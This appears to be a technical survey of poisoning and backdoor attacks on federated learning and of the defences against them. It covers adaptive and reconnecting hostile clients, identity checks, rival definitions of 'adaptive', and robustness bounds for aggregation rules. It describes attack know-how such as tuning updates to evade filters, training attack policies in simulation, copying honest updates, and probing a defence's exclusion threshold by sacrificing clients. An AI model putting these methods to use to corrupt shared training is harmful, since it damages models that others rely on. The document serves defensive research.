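A server does not normally tell clients whether it used their updates, but an attacker can try to infer this from the next global model. This is easy with Krum, because the server uses a single update. If the global model has changed by exactly the vector a client sent, Krum selected that client's update or an identical one.

Averaging makes the signal much weaker. Suppose one of ten clients sends a value 0.4 below the honest average. If the server accepts it, the result moves by only 0.04. If the honest average itself varies by about 0.1 from round to round, the attacker would need about 25 rounds to tell acceptance from chance with reasonable confidence. A model with millions of parameters gives the attacker a better signal. Honest updates have almost no component along a randomly chosen direction, so movement in that direction is good evidence that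 the server accepted the hostile update.

*Stealth by Conformity* (2025) uses this kind of feedback to adjust the attacker's loss, which has a harmful part and a part that makes the update resemble honest ones. The hostile client estimates whether the last global model incorporated its contribution and changes the balance between the two parts accordingly. This lets the attacker correct the weighting during training instead of choosing it by hand, as the classical weighted loss requires. The paper reports that this raised attack success against several robust aggregation rules.

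With reinforcement learning, the attacker looks for a strategy that works over many rounds instead of reacting to the last one. In *Learning to Attack Federated Learning* (Li, Sun and Zheng, 2022), the attacker first uses the global models that the server sends out to estimate what the clients' data look like. The attacker then builds a simulated federation from this estimate and uses it to train a policy, which is a function that takes the current state of training and returns a hostile update. The reward during this training is the damage to the global model. In the paper's experiments, the resulting attacks did more damage than earlier untargeted ones, even under robust aggregation.

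The attacker learns most of the policy in simulation. The policy may stop changing once the attacker applies it to the real federation, but the updates it produces still vary with the current global model. The attack therefore depends on the accuracy of the simulation. If the attacker misjudges the clients' data or simulates the wrong aggregation rule, the policy may be poorly suited to the real federation. Li and colleagues derived a bound on the loss from misjudging the data.

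All these attacks become harder if hostile clients cannot read the global model. To protect privacy, Avent and colleagues propose hiding the model by having each client train inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that the device's owner cannot inspect. The server would first check that this environment runs the approved training code, then send the model encrypted so that only the environment can read it. A hostile client could not then read the global model or edit its update, but it could still supply poisoned training data prepared in advance.

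Many phones lack such an environment, or have one too weak for training a model. The attacker may also obtain released versions of the model, which would give it the same signal more slowly. The server can more readily limit when each client takes part. Avent and colleagues observe that the server decides at which stages a client sees and influences the model, and suggest that this control could support defences that also adapt during training.

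### Excluded clients that return

A server that identifies a hostile client may exclude it from further rounds. If anyone can connect and the server keeps no reliable record of past participants, the client can return with a different attack. The survey *Adaptive Adversaries in Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Szeląg, Chin and Yip, 2025) calls such participants reconnecting malicious clients. In its simulation, the clients returned at a fixed point in training with a stealthier attack, and accuracy fell significantly.

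Szeląg and colleagues then tested whether identity checks would stop these attackers. IEEE Access published the peer-reviewed follow-up in September 2025, and the details here come from the preprint. One server and 20 clients trained a small neural network on 70,692 responses to a 2015 American health survey to predict from a person's answers whether they had diabetes. The clients received equal shares of the data, about 3,500 responses each if the researchers divided the whole set.

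The hostile clients began with Gaussian noise (mean 2, standard deviation 2). After the server disconnected a client, that client reconnected and switched to A Little Is Enough, an attack by Baruch and colleagues that keeps malicious updates within the spread of honest ones. Each client returned on its own schedule to make it harder to link the new connection to the old one. The researchers ran 50 rounds with Krum and 50 with trimmed mean, then repeated both runs with identity checks.

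The table shows the main-task accuracy that Szeląg and colleagues report.

| Aggregation rule | Average over training, reconnection possible | Final, reconnection possible | Final, with identity checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 0.678 | 0.505 | 0.740 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.679 | 0.581 | 0.746 |

The preprint does not give the share of people with diabetes in the data, which determines how accurate guessing would be. A widely used cleaned version of this survey has exactly 70,692 responses, half of them from people with diabetes or prediabetes. If this is the dataset, guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. In that case, the final model under Krum was hardly better than guessing, and the one under trimmed mean kept about a third of the advantage over guessing that the model had with identity checks.

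The averages are much less extreme than the final figures. Accuracy repeatedly fell when hostile clients returned, then recovered, so the final figure depends partly on when training stopped. Under Krum, each recovery reached a lower level than the one before, which suggests lasting damage and not just an unlucky final round. A server that tested each new model could still have kept an earlier, better version. Researchers would need several runs with different random seeds to tell how much of the difference between 0.505 and 0.581 comes from the aggregation rule.

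The preprint also does not state how many clients were hostile. It mentions the usual assumption that attackers make up less than half of the clients, which would allow at most nine out of 20. In the A Little Is Enough attack, the hostile clients moved each parameter by 0.9 standard deviations. The formula that Baruch and colleagues used in their example gives 0.84 for seven hostile clients out of 20 and 1.04 for eight, and a variant that counts only the honest clients gives 0.91 for nine. The experiment may therefore have used seven to nine hostile clients, but researchers often choose the size of the shift by hand, as Baruch and colleagues did in their own tests.

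It is hard to judge whether the result is alarming without knowing what share of the clients were malicious. If there were 20 clients, a fall to chance level would be a striking failure of Krum if two of them were malicious, but much less surprising if nine were, because nine is more than Krum's guarantee allows.

### From omitting an update to excluding a client

Neither Krum nor trimmed mean identifies hostile clients. If the server disconnected every client whose update Krum ignored, it would lose 19 of its 20 clients in the first round.

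Trimmed mean trims each parameter separately instead of treating an update as a whole. If it drops the two highest and two lowest of 20 values for each parameter, a typical honest client loses about a fifth of its values in every round. The formula that Szeląg and colleagues cite removes individual values, although they describe the rule as removing clients at both ends of the distribution.

The server must therefore have used another test to decide which clients to disconnect, such as a limit on how often a client's values may be extreme. The preprint does not explain this step, although the whole defence depends on it. It acknowledges that a server can exclude a malicious client only after detecting it. To avoid disconnecting honest clients, it recommends reputation systems, which judge clients by their behaviour over time.

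A mistake also does more harm when exclusion is permanent. An aggregation rule that wrongly omits an honest update loses one contribution, but the client can contribute again in the next round. If a server permanently bans clients and has a 1% chance of wrongly banning each honest client per round, it will have banned about 40% of them after 50 rounds. Wrongful bans may have done little harm in the experiment, where each client held an equal share of the same survey. In a federation with non-IID data, the banned clients would probably be the ones with unusual data, which the model could not learn from anyone else.

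The hostile clients in the experiment were easy to detect because they began with strong random noise. With trimmed mean, the server still missed some of them at first. Szeląg and colleagues explain that the rule removes equal numbers of the highest and lowest values, so when most hostile values lie at one end, some of them remain. Accuracy fluctuated until the server had excluded these clients too.

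The identity check worked because the hostile clients revealed themselves with a crude noise attack before they tried the stealthier A Little Is Enough. An attacker who wanted to stay in the federation would skip the noise and could use the stealthier attack from the first round. The experiment did not include such an attacker, and the server might never detect it or check its identity against a list of excluded clients.

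### What an identity check can establish

The check uses identity-based identification, a kind of cryptographic login in which a client's public key is derived from a string that names it. With an ordinary public key, someone has to certify that the key belongs to its owner. Here the name takes the place of the certificate. The protocol has these steps:

1. The server creates a pair of master keys, one public and one secret.
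2. The client sends the string that identifies it, and the server uses the master keys to compute a secret key for that string.
3. The client sends a commitment, a value that fixes some random numbers it has chosen without revealing them.
4. The server replies with a random challenge.
5. The client computes a response that it could produce only with its secret key, and the server checks it.

The server admits the client if the response is correct and the name is not on its list of excluded clients. Szeląg and colleagues chose an elliptic-curve scheme, which keeps the calculations light enough for small devices.

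These steps prove that a client holds the secret key for the name it has given, but not that it has only one name. In the sample output reproduced in the preprint, the client sends the server a long, random-looking identifier, and the server responds with a secret key for it. Nothing in the exchange ties the identifier to a person, an organisation or a particular device, so an excluded client could generate a new identifier, receive a new key and pass every step.

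Szeląg and colleagues recognise that their approach relies on identities that are hard to change. They expect it to work best in cloud environments, where an attacker may struggle to replace an identity, depending on how the operator configured the system. In the experiment, the hostile clients did not try to return under new names. The result therefore shows that a list of excluded clients works when clients cannot or do not change their names, but a much simpler list would also work in that case.

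The difficulty of obtaining a new identity depends on who may join. In a cross-silo federation of 20 hospitals, the members know one another, and an excluded hospital could hardly come back as a different one. *Flamingo* assumes, for a different purpose, that the set of clients is fixed before training starts. If the operator enforces a fixed client list and gives each client one key, an outsider cannot join later under a new name. An app that anyone can install has no such list, so its operator would have to tie identities to something scarce, such as a verified account or a key built into the phone's hardware. Even then, an attacker with many accounts or phones could replace each excluded client with another.

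The experiment also lacks the comparisons to separate the effect of reconnecting from that of switching attacks. Szeląg and colleagues compared hostile clients that could return with hostile clients that could not. The clients that could not return were soon gone, so most of the gain from identity checks could reflect training without attackers. Testing whether the switch matters would have required clients that return and send Gaussian noise again, as well as clients that use A Little Is Enough from the start. A run without attackers would have shown whether 0.740 and 0.746 are normal for this model or still reflect some damage.

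### A prepared switch between two attacks

The clients in this experiment first sent noise, and after being excluded they returned with the A Little Is Enough attack. The researchers chose both attacks and their settings in advance, and the clients made the same switch whether the server used Krum or trimmed mean.

The scripted client still reacts to the server, because it switches only when the server excludes it. In the earlier survey, the clients returned at a fixed point in training instead. The follow-up can reasonably count as a very limited form of adaptation, with one yes-or-no signal and one prepared response. It meets Avent and colleagues' definition of a dynamic adversary, since the attack changes as training progresses, but it would not meet a definition that requires the attacker to fit its update to the deployed defence.

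A more capable attacker could use reconnection to learn about the defence. Suppose the server excludes any client that deviates by more than some unknown limit between 0 and 8. A hostile client first tries a deviation of 4. If the server excludes it, the limit is below 4, so the client reconnects and tries 2. If the server accepts 2, the client tries 3. Each attempt halves the range of possible limits, and after seven attempts the attacker knows the limit to within about 0.06. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already suggested sacrificing a client to find the permitted length of an update.

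If excluded clients can reconnect freely, an attacker loses nothing when an attempt fails, whereas an attacker who cannot easily obtain new identities loses one client each time. An identity check could therefore limit how much an attacker learns about the defence, even if it cannot detect a hostile update. To measure this benefit, researchers would have to test the check against clients that choose each new attack based on which earlier ones led to exclusion.

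## What each definition covers and what it leaves out

According to several papers, researchers have not agreed on what an adaptive attacker is. In 2023, Krauß and Dmitrienko wrote that most authors had tested their defences against an "adaptive attacker" but meant different things by it, so readers could not judge how well a defence detects attacks or compare it with others. A year later, Krauß and colleagues made the same criticism of eight papers on filtering. They objected that defence papers typically use a weak optimisation method, don't explain their method, or leave out adaptive attackers.

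Szeląg and colleagues wrote in 2025 that because adaptive adversaries are not yet well defined, researchers are "not yet fully certain" how large the threat is. The lack of a definition explains only part of the uncertainty. Much of it would remain even if researchers agreed on one, because they would still have to measure the threat. But until they agree, each measurement describes a different attacker under the same name.

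The first two papers share two authors, and Szeląg and colleagues cite the 2024 paper's criticism, so the three papers are not independent sources. Each proposes its own definition, which for Szeląg and colleagues is the reconnecting client, and presents it as more realistic than earlier ones. Yet the attackers they describe differ widely, since one has read the server's code and another only notices that the server has disconnected it. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, who are outside this group, offer some support in *Fake or Compromised?*, where they call research on poisoning "plagued with confusion" because papers assume attackers with different capabilities.

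Szeląg and colleagues describe adaptive adversaries in two different ways. Their introduction describes them as attackers who modify their behaviour during the attack. The next section says the term mostly refers to adjusting an attack's settings for stealth and damage, and gives the weighted loss as the first example. An attacker who chooses the weight $\alpha$ before the first round and never changes it fits the second description but not the first.

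### Six definitions side by side

The table compares six meanings of "adaptive" in federated learning. Krauß and Dmitrienko describe both the weighted loss and the strong adaptive adversary, and the range constraints come from AutoAdapt. Fang and colleagues, and later Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, developed attacks tailored to particular aggregation rules. Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues describe the adversary that adapts round by round in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, where they call it "dynamic".

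Every client receives the global model, so the feedback column lists only what the attacker must learn about how the server reacted to the attacker's earlier updates.

| Definition | What the attacker knows | What it changes | When | Feedback it needs | Attacks covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted loss | The detection measure | Its training loss | Before sending an update; once is enough | None | Backdoor; model poisoning, usually with poisoned data |
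| Strong adaptive | The server's code and defence | Several losses, individual parameters, scaling, training data | Before, during or after local training | None | Backdoor and untargeted; data and model poisoning |
| Range-constrained | The detection measures, and their honest range on its own clients | Its training loss, with a multiplier for each limit | During local training, with new ranges every round | None | Designed for backdoors; model poisoning, usually with poisoned data |
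| Rule-tailored | The aggregation rule, sometimes also the honest updates | The direction and size of its update | Every round, before sending | None | Untargeted; model poisoning |
| Round-by-round | Not specified | Any setting of the attack | As training progresses | None | Backdoor and untargeted; data and model poisoning |
| Reconnecting | That the server has excluded it | The whole attack | On rejoining | Exclusion | Not limited; tested with untargeted model poisoning |

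Only the reconnecting-client definition requires the attacker to get feedback. An attacker can meet the other five without learning whether the server accepted any update, even though adapting ordinarily means responding to what happens. The round-by-round definition requires only that the attacker can change the attack, so a schedule written before training would meet it.

The coverage column is also broader than the evidence behind it. Krauß and Dmitrienko's strong adaptive adversary may carry out untargeted attacks, and they tested three: random label flipping, sign flipping and adding noise to the model. Their defence, MESAS, classified 95% of the updates correctly under label flipping and all of them under the other two, but according to a footnote, these results exclude adaptation. So of the nine poisoning attacks by a strong adaptive adversary that they say MESAS withstands, three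 were not adapted to it. FLAME, a defence which they say an adaptive attacker can circumvent, classified every update correctly in all three tests.

The related terms "static" and "dynamic" can also cause confusion. *Decoding FL Defenses*, which examines how researchers test defences, calls Fang and colleagues' attack "Stat-Opt" and Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's "Dyn-Opt". In these names, "static" means that the attacker gets the harmful direction from a fixed formula, the reversed signs of the average honest update, and "dynamic" means that the attacker chooses the direction to suit the data. Both calculate a new update in every round, so the labels don't correspond to Kairouz and colleagues' distinction between attackers who can and cannot change their attack during training.

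*When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) adds coordination to the definition. In its "dynamically adaptive" attacks, a hostile server directs many clients in real time, some to carry out untargeted attacks and others targeted ones. The paper contrasts these attacks with "static or independently acting adversaries", but coordination and adaptation are separate properties. Hostile clients can coordinate without adapting if they agree on one fixed vector before training. In XFED, each client works alone but adjusts to every new global model.

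### Four attacks, six verdicts

The next table applies the definitions to four attacks. In the first, the client sends Gaussian noise. In the second, it uses A Little Is Enough with a fixed $z$. In the third, it trains a backdoor with a weighted loss tuned once to a known filter. In the fourth, it sends noise until the server excludes it, then returns and uses A Little Is Enough.

| Attack | Weighted loss | Strong adaptive | Range-constrained | Rule-tailored | Round-by-round | Reconnecting |
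|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | No | Allowed | No | No | No | No |
| A Little Is Enough, fixed $z$ | No | Allowed | No | No | Unclear | No |
| Backdoor tuned once to a filter | Yes | Allowed | No | Arguable | No | No |
| Noise, then A Little Is Enough | No | Allowed | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Every entry in the strong adaptive column is "allowed" because the definition lists an attacker's powers rather than describing a particular attack. An attacker who has read the server's code but sends only noise is still a strong adaptive adversary. The term is therefore better suited to stating what a defence should withstand than to describing an experiment, since readers can't tell from it whether a test used a carefully fitted backdoor or a fixed recipe.

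Gaussian noise is otherwise a clear case, since its settings never change and it ignores the defence.

A Little Is Enough is harder to classify. The client never changes $z$, but it recalculates the mean and standard deviation of honest updates in each round. Kairouz and colleagues say that a static adversary fixes the "attack parameters" at the start, so the attack is static if they mean $z$. Elsewhere they describe an adaptive user as one who modifies training data or model updates as training progresses, which could include this client. But that reading is so broad that it might also include a client that trains on the same wrong labels in every round, since its update depends on the current global model. The narrower reading still classes some attacks as static.

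The backdoor attacker studies the filter and then never changes its approach. The reconnecting client changes its approach but makes the same switch whatever rule the server uses. The weighted-loss definition covers only the backdoor attacker, and the round-by-round definition covers only the reconnecting client. Whether the tuned backdoor is also rule-tailored depends on whether the filter counts as part of the aggregation rule, and on whether the term can cover an attacker who isn't trying to maximize general damage.

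Because the definitions differ, two defences could both truthfully be described as protection against adaptive adversaries while stopping different attacks. A list of excluded identities may keep out a reconnecting client, but it does not stop a backdoor that the filter fails to detect. Stricter filtering might catch the backdoor but still let an excluded client return under a new name.

A definition based on change over time also gives little information about how hard an update is to detect. Suppose one client has used A Little Is Enough from the start, and another switches to it only after being excluded. Given the same global model, data and $z$, they send identical updates in the next round. Only the second client counts as adaptive, but a server that judges each round separately faces the same detection problem with both. A server that keeps records may be able to use the difference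 in their histories.

### The older meaning in cryptography

*Flamingo* uses "adaptive" in the cryptographic sense, for an adversary that can use what it has already learned to decide whom to corrupt next while a protocol runs. Canetti, Feige and colleagues used the term this way in *Adaptively Secure Multi-Party Computation* (1996). A static adversary must choose which parties to corrupt before the protocol starts, but it may still react to everything it sees and, if the threat model allows misbehaviour, send whatever messages it likes.

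All four attacks above are static in this sense if the attacker controls the same machines throughout. That includes the reconnecting client, because rejoining under a new name does not corrupt another participant. A cryptographic proof against static adversaries may therefore cover attackers that federated learning papers would call adaptive, although such proofs usually concern privacy or the correctness of a computation rather than poisoning.

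When the attacker chooses its victims matters most in cross-device federations. Suppose the server picks 50 phones per round from a million. An attacker who took over 1,000 phones before training controls 0.1% of them, and on average one of its phones takes part every 20 rounds. An attacker who could take over phones after the server picked them would need only 26 for a majority in that round. A defence that relies on an honest majority would be fairly safe from the first attacker but useless against the second. Many federations may reasonably leave the second attacker out of their threat models, because breaking into 26 particular phones within minutes would be very difficult, but they should state that assumption.

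*Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Gabrielli and Tolomei, 2026) studies federations without a server, in which participants exchange models with their neighbours. The attacker selects which participants to corrupt so that the poison spreads as far as possible. It makes this choice before training starts, so it is not adaptive in the cryptographic sense, however carefully it chooses its victims. Some earlier papers had placed the hostile participants at random, and one had used the last ones in the numbering. Gabrielli and Tolomei warn that a defence tested this way may look good only because the attackers were poorly placed.

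They consider placement irrelevant when a central server combines the updates, since a poisoned update that passes the server reaches everyone in one round. This is true of a client's position in the network, but which clients the adversary controls could still matter in other ways. For example, some clients hold data that make it easier to estimate what honest clients will send.

### The older meaning in work on adversarial examples

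An adversarial example is an input, such as a slightly altered photograph, designed to make a trained model err. Researchers who study defences against such inputs call an attack adaptive if it is designed for the particular defence being tested. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues set out this approach in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), where they broke 13 published defences. Many of those defences had already withstood adaptive attacks by their own authors, but those attacks were too weak.

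In this definition, "adaptive" describes how thoroughly someone has tested a defence. The tester must have understood the defence and made a serious attempt to defeat it, but the attack doesn't have to change over time or respond to anything once it is under way. The tuned backdoor would count, and so would attacks tailored to an aggregation rule. The prepared switch from noise to the A Little Is Enough attack would not, because the researchers did not design it around the defence under test.

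*BoBa* (2024) applies this meaning to federated learning. It defines an adaptive attack as one "specifically designed to defeat the proposed defense", which here is a backdoor defence that infers what kinds of data clients hold and groups them accordingly. In the test, hostile clients manipulated their gradients to mislead this inference. They also pretended to hold data from every category, which should have placed them in more groups and improved their chances of selection.

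The attempt failed. The server did not select the hostile clients more often than under the ordinary attack, and the backdoor's success rate was 0.0004, compared with 0.00015 without adaptation. The paper plausibly attributes this failure to the grouping method, which puts every client into about the same number of groups whatever data it seems to have. The paper acknowledges that many other adaptive strategies are possible, and one failed attempt is little evidence about whether those would work.

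The attack in *BoBa* meets the paper's own definition of adaptive, even though it achieved almost nothing. An adaptive attack can fail because the defence is strong or because the attack was weak, so readers need to know what the researchers tried and how much effort they put in.

### One definition or a declared list

The main argument for a single definition is that it would make results easier to compare. If every paper on filtering tested its defence with AutoAdapt under the same conditions, readers could at least compare the figures directly. Krauß and colleagues offer their method as a new baseline for roughly this reason. A single definition would also stop authors from choosing a weak attack and calling it adaptive.

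But a definition tied to one method has that method's limits. AutoAdapt needs a loss that training can reduce, so a defence might pass only because nobody had found a suitable loss for it. The definition would not cover attackers who return after exclusion, or untargeted attackers unless someone rewrote the objective. Researchers would also have an incentive to build defences that stop the standard attack and little else, and that attack would become outdated as researchers found stronger ones. In 2019, Fang and colleagues' attack looked like a good estimate of the worst case, but two years later Shejwalkar and Houmansadr did much more damage.

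Krauß and Dmitrienko's definition allows any strategy, including ones nobody has invented yet, so new attacks don't make it outdated. But this also means that no set of experiments can show that a defence withstands every adversary the definition covers.

The alternative is to drop the label and declare five things about the attacker: its goal, its knowledge, its capabilities, the feedback it receives and its budget. Kairouz and colleagues argued for something similar in 2019, writing that clearly defined capabilities are "necessary for the community to weigh the value of proposed defenses". They proposed five characteristics:

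- whether the attacker poisons data, poisons updates or alters inputs to the finished model;
- whether it can inspect the current model, only an outdated version or neither;
- whether hostile clients can cooperate within a round, only across rounds or not at all;
- whether it can take part once or continuously;
- whether it can change the attack during training.

Kairouz and colleagues say that their list is incomplete. It omits knowledge of the aggregation rule, which is central to most of the definitions above. *Decoding FL Defenses* does cover it. In its experiments, the attacker wants to lower accuracy on all inputs, knows the rule, normally sees every client's gradients and controls 20% of the clients, whose updates it can edit. It also receives the global model in every round. The description does not specify what the attacker learns about the server's reaction or how many attempts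 it gets.

A full declaration for Krauß and colleagues' test of the weighted loss would be short. The attacker aims to plant a backdoor without lowering main-task accuracy and knows that the server measures cosine distance. The attacker fully controls nine of 20 clients, gets no feedback and tries nine values of $\alpha$ on its own machine. The reconnecting clients aim to lower accuracy. They can edit their updates and rejoin freely, learn when the server excludes them, and have one prepared switch. Their declaration should also include the number of hostile clients, but the preprint does not give it. A required list would have revealed that omission before anyone tried to interpret the result.

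A list allows more possible attackers than anyone will test. Kairouz and colleagues' five characteristics alone allow 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 108 combinations, or 72 without attacks on the finished model, and authors can pick the ones that suit their defence. Two papers might describe their attackers in detail and still have no attacker in common. A list can also omit something important because nobody has thought of it, as happened with the placement of hostile participants in federations without a server.

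Some of these combinations are redundant. Kairouz and colleagues point out that an effective defence against an attacker who sees the model and edits its updates would also work against one who can't see the model or can only poison data, because the first attacker could do anything the second does. This holds only if everything else is equal, including the number of clients each attacker controls. An attacker who can only poison data may control far more clients, and a defence that works when 1% of clients edit their updates may fail when 20% train on false labels.

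Attackers can be strong in different ways, so the label "strong" doesn't rank them on a single scale. Krauß and Dmitrienko's strong adaptive adversary has the server's code and unlimited computing power, but must control less than half of the clients in each round. An attacker who controls 60% of a round's clients could defeat Krum by submitting identical vectors, with little computing power and without having read the server's code.

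Researchers disagree about which goal makes an attack stronger. *Decoding FL Defenses* calls backdoor attacks "much weaker" than untargeted ones because they affect only some inputs. Krauß and Dmitrienko consider backdoors the greater risk because they are harder for the operator to detect. Both judgements are reasonable, but they use different criteria.

A declared list is therefore the better basis for a claim about security, because readers can see which attackers the claim covers. A shared attack would still be useful as a minimum test. This could be AutoAdapt for filters whose measures it can handle, and Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's attacks for robust aggregation rules. Authors would then report the results of the shared test and of their own best attempt to break the defence, along with the knowledge, clients and number of trials used in each.

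## Limits on the damage that hold for any attacker

A worst-case guarantee against Byzantine clients covers any updates they could send, so it avoids the dispute over what "adaptive" means. The important question is how much harm those updates can still do under the guarantee.

### How close a rule can get to the honest average

Ideally, the server would average the honest updates and ignore the rest, but it doesn't know which ones are honest. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, measure how close an aggregation rule $F$ comes to this ideal. They call a rule $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for any $n$ updates $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and any group $S$ of $n-f$ of them,

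$$\lVert F(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar x_S \rVert^2 \;\le\; \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S} \lVert x_i - \bar x_S \rVert^2 ,$$

where $\bar x_S$ is the group's average. The right-hand side is $\kappa$ times the group's variance. The inequality has to hold for every group of that size, so it also holds for the honest clients, whoever they are. Both sides are squared, so a $\kappa$ of 4 allows the result to lie up to two standard deviations from the honest average.

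No rule can have a $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f)$. Suppose there are 20 clients, nine of them hostile, and eleven clients send 0 while nine send 1. If the nine that sent 1 are hostile, the honest clients all sent 0, so their variance is zero and the rule must return 0. But the hostile clients could instead be nine of those that sent 0. The honest updates are then two 0s and nine 1s, with an average of 0.82 and a variance of 0.149. The server receives the same 20 numbers and returns 0 again, so its squared error is 0.669, which is 4.5 times the variance.

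The table compares this lower bound with the values of $\kappa$ that Allouah and colleagues prove for three rules. The Krum column is for a slightly altered version of that rule.

| Hostile clients | Lowest possible $\kappa$ | Trimmed mean | Krum | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 20 | 4.5 | 148.5 | 33 | 121 |
| 2 of 20 | 0.125 | 0.84 | 6.75 | 5.06 |
| 1 of 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 6.01 | 4.01 |

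The lowest worst-case error that any rule of this kind can guarantee is about 2.1 standard deviations with nine hostile clients out of 20, 0.35 with two out of 20, and 0.03 with one in 1,000. Krauß and Dmitrienko's main tests used the first of these shares, where even the best possible guarantee is weak.

The guarantees for Krum and the median hardly improve as attackers become rarer. This is a limit of the methods themselves, not just of the proofs. If 500 honest clients send −1 and 500 send 1, their average is 0. A single hostile client that also sends 1 moves the median to 1, one standard deviation from the honest average, and Krum selects 1 as well.

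Allouah and colleagues propose a remedy called nearest neighbour mixing. Before applying its aggregation rule, the server replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates nearest to it, including itself. They prove that a rule with a given $\kappa$ has a value of at most $\frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa+1)$ after mixing. For Krum with one hostile client in 1,000, mixing lowers the bound from 6.01 to 0.056. With two in 20, the bound after mixing is 6.9, which is no better than Krum's 6.75 without it.

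Mixing helped much more in their experiments than this formula suggests. They divided MNIST very unevenly among 17 clients, four of them hostile, and ran five attacks. With mixing, Krum's lowest accuracy across the attacks rose from 10.2% to 70.1%, the median's from 19.5% to 75.2%, and trimmed mean's from 27.5% to 79.0%. Without an attack, accuracy was 98.0%. The results do not establish a worst case, because each figure is the highest accuracy reached during training and another attack might have done more damage.

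### The error that differing data leave behind

The permitted error grows with the variance of the honest updates. Larger samples and momentum reduce the random part of that variance, but clients with non-IID data would send different updates even if they calculated everything exactly.

Let $G^2$ be an upper limit on the honest clients' average squared distance from their mean gradient. If each client computes its gradient on all its data, Allouah and colleagues prove that $T$ steps of training with an $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule produce a model whose squared gradient on the honest data is at most

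$$4\kappa G^2 + \frac{C}{T} ,$$

where $C$ depends on the starting model and the smoothness of the loss. The second term vanishes with longer training, but the first one stays. The bound covers the whole of training, so it also applies to attackers who spread small deviations over many rounds.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi prove in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* that no algorithm can avoid an error of this kind in general. If a share $\delta$ of the clients is hostile, the remaining squared gradient is at least of order $\delta G^2$ for some sets of client data. An odd-looking update may come from an attacker or from an honest client with rare data, and the server can't tell which from what it receives, however much computing it does. It therefore risks losing the rare data if it ignores the update and letting in an attack if it accepts it.

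Their mimic attack exploits this ambiguity. All hostile clients copy the update of one honest client, which gives that client's data far too much weight. A filter that checks each update separately cannot detect the copies, because they are identical to an honest update. In a test on MNIST with five hostile clients out of 25, Krum's accuracy was 90.4% with IID data but 37.3% when the clients held different digits. The median's accuracy fell from 90.8% to 64.3%. Plain averaging did better than either, with 93.2% and 92.7%.

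*PRODIGY* (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025) therefore gives less weight to updates that agree too closely with their neighbours. This should reduce the influence of exact copies, but an attacker could vary the copies slightly, and updates from honest clients with similar data might also get less weight.

As in the earlier filter example, the harm depends on the size of the error relative to the average of the honest updates. With two hostile clients out of 20, even the best possible rule can be off by 0.35 standard deviations. If the honest updates average 1.0, a standard deviation of 0.5 allows an error of about 0.18, while a standard deviation of 3 allows 1.06, enough to make the result slightly negative.

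### When an honest majority is not enough

A fixed limit $G^2$ on the disagreement between honest clients' gradients is often unrealistic. Even in simple linear regression, these gradients can drift apart without limit as the model moves away from its best value. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) therefore allows the disagreement to grow with the size of the average honest gradient $g$, up to $G^2 + B^2\lVert g\rVert^2$.

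They prove that under this assumption an algorithm can guarantee a bounded error only if

$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2} .$$

With $B=0$, this is the usual requirement of an honest majority. With $B^2=2$, hostile clients must make up less than 25%, and with $B^2=8$ less than 10%. Below the threshold, the final loss on honest data can still exceed its minimum by at least

$$\frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\cdot G^2 ,$$

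where $\mu$ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. For 20 clients and $B^2=2$, the middle fraction is 0.17 with two hostile clients and 1 with four. With five, the denominator is zero and no guarantee is possible.

This may explain why researchers had seen failures with well under 50% of clients hostile. In one of the paper's tests on MNIST, each of ten honest clients held images of a single digit, and between one and nine hostile clients flipped the signs of their updates. Four robust rules, all combined with nearest neighbour mixing, consistently failed once more than a quarter of the clients were hostile. Sign flipping is a static attack, so these failures required no adaptation. The researchers could only approximate $B$ for this task, and the test doesn't show that every other rule would have failed at the same point.

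*Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) extends the earlier lower bounds by constructing two learning problems that have different solutions but produce the same result under a robust aggregation rule. Any training method that relies on that result must take the same steps in both problems, so it reaches a wrong solution in at least one.

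Extra assumptions can remove some of these limits. If a model is large enough to fit every honest client's data at once, the honest gradients all approach zero at the same solution, and an attacker stands out more as training continues. Karimireddy and co-authors prove that the error can then vanish if $B^2 < 1/(60c\delta)$, where $c$ is a constant of the aggregation rule. They expect most realistic models to be large enough. But even with $c=1$, $B^2$ must be below 0.083 when 20% of clients are hostile, which allows very little disagreement, compared with 16.7 when 0.1% are hostile.

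Trusted data can help even when most clients are hostile. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) bounds the remaining error for a server that has its own trusted dataset. The method needs only one honest client and does not require the number of hostile clients as an input. This is compatible with the proof that $f$ must be below $n/2$, because the trusted data give the server information that was not in the example's 20 numbers.

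### Certifying individual predictions

The bounds so far concern the model's gradient or average loss, whereas a certified defence guarantees individual predictions. *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) proposes training many global models, each on a small random group of clients, and combining their predictions for each input by vote.

One of their tests used smartphone sensor data from 30 people, each treated as a client, to recognise activities such as walking and sitting. They trained a model for each of the 435 possible pairs of clients. If two clients are hostile, 57 pairs contain at least one of them. In the worst case, all 57 models switch their votes from the leading label to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by 114 votes. A label that leads by more than 114 votes therefore stays in the lead, whatever the two clients send.

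In general, with $n$ clients and groups of $k$, the prediction is safe against $m$ hostile clients if

$$p_1 - p_2 > 2 - 2\,\frac{\binom{n-m}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} ,$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two leading labels' shares of the vote without an attack. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the models classify correctly and for which this guarantee holds. In the sensor test it falls to zero at nine hostile clients, because 225 of the 435 pairs then contain a hostile client and even a unanimous vote could be overturned.

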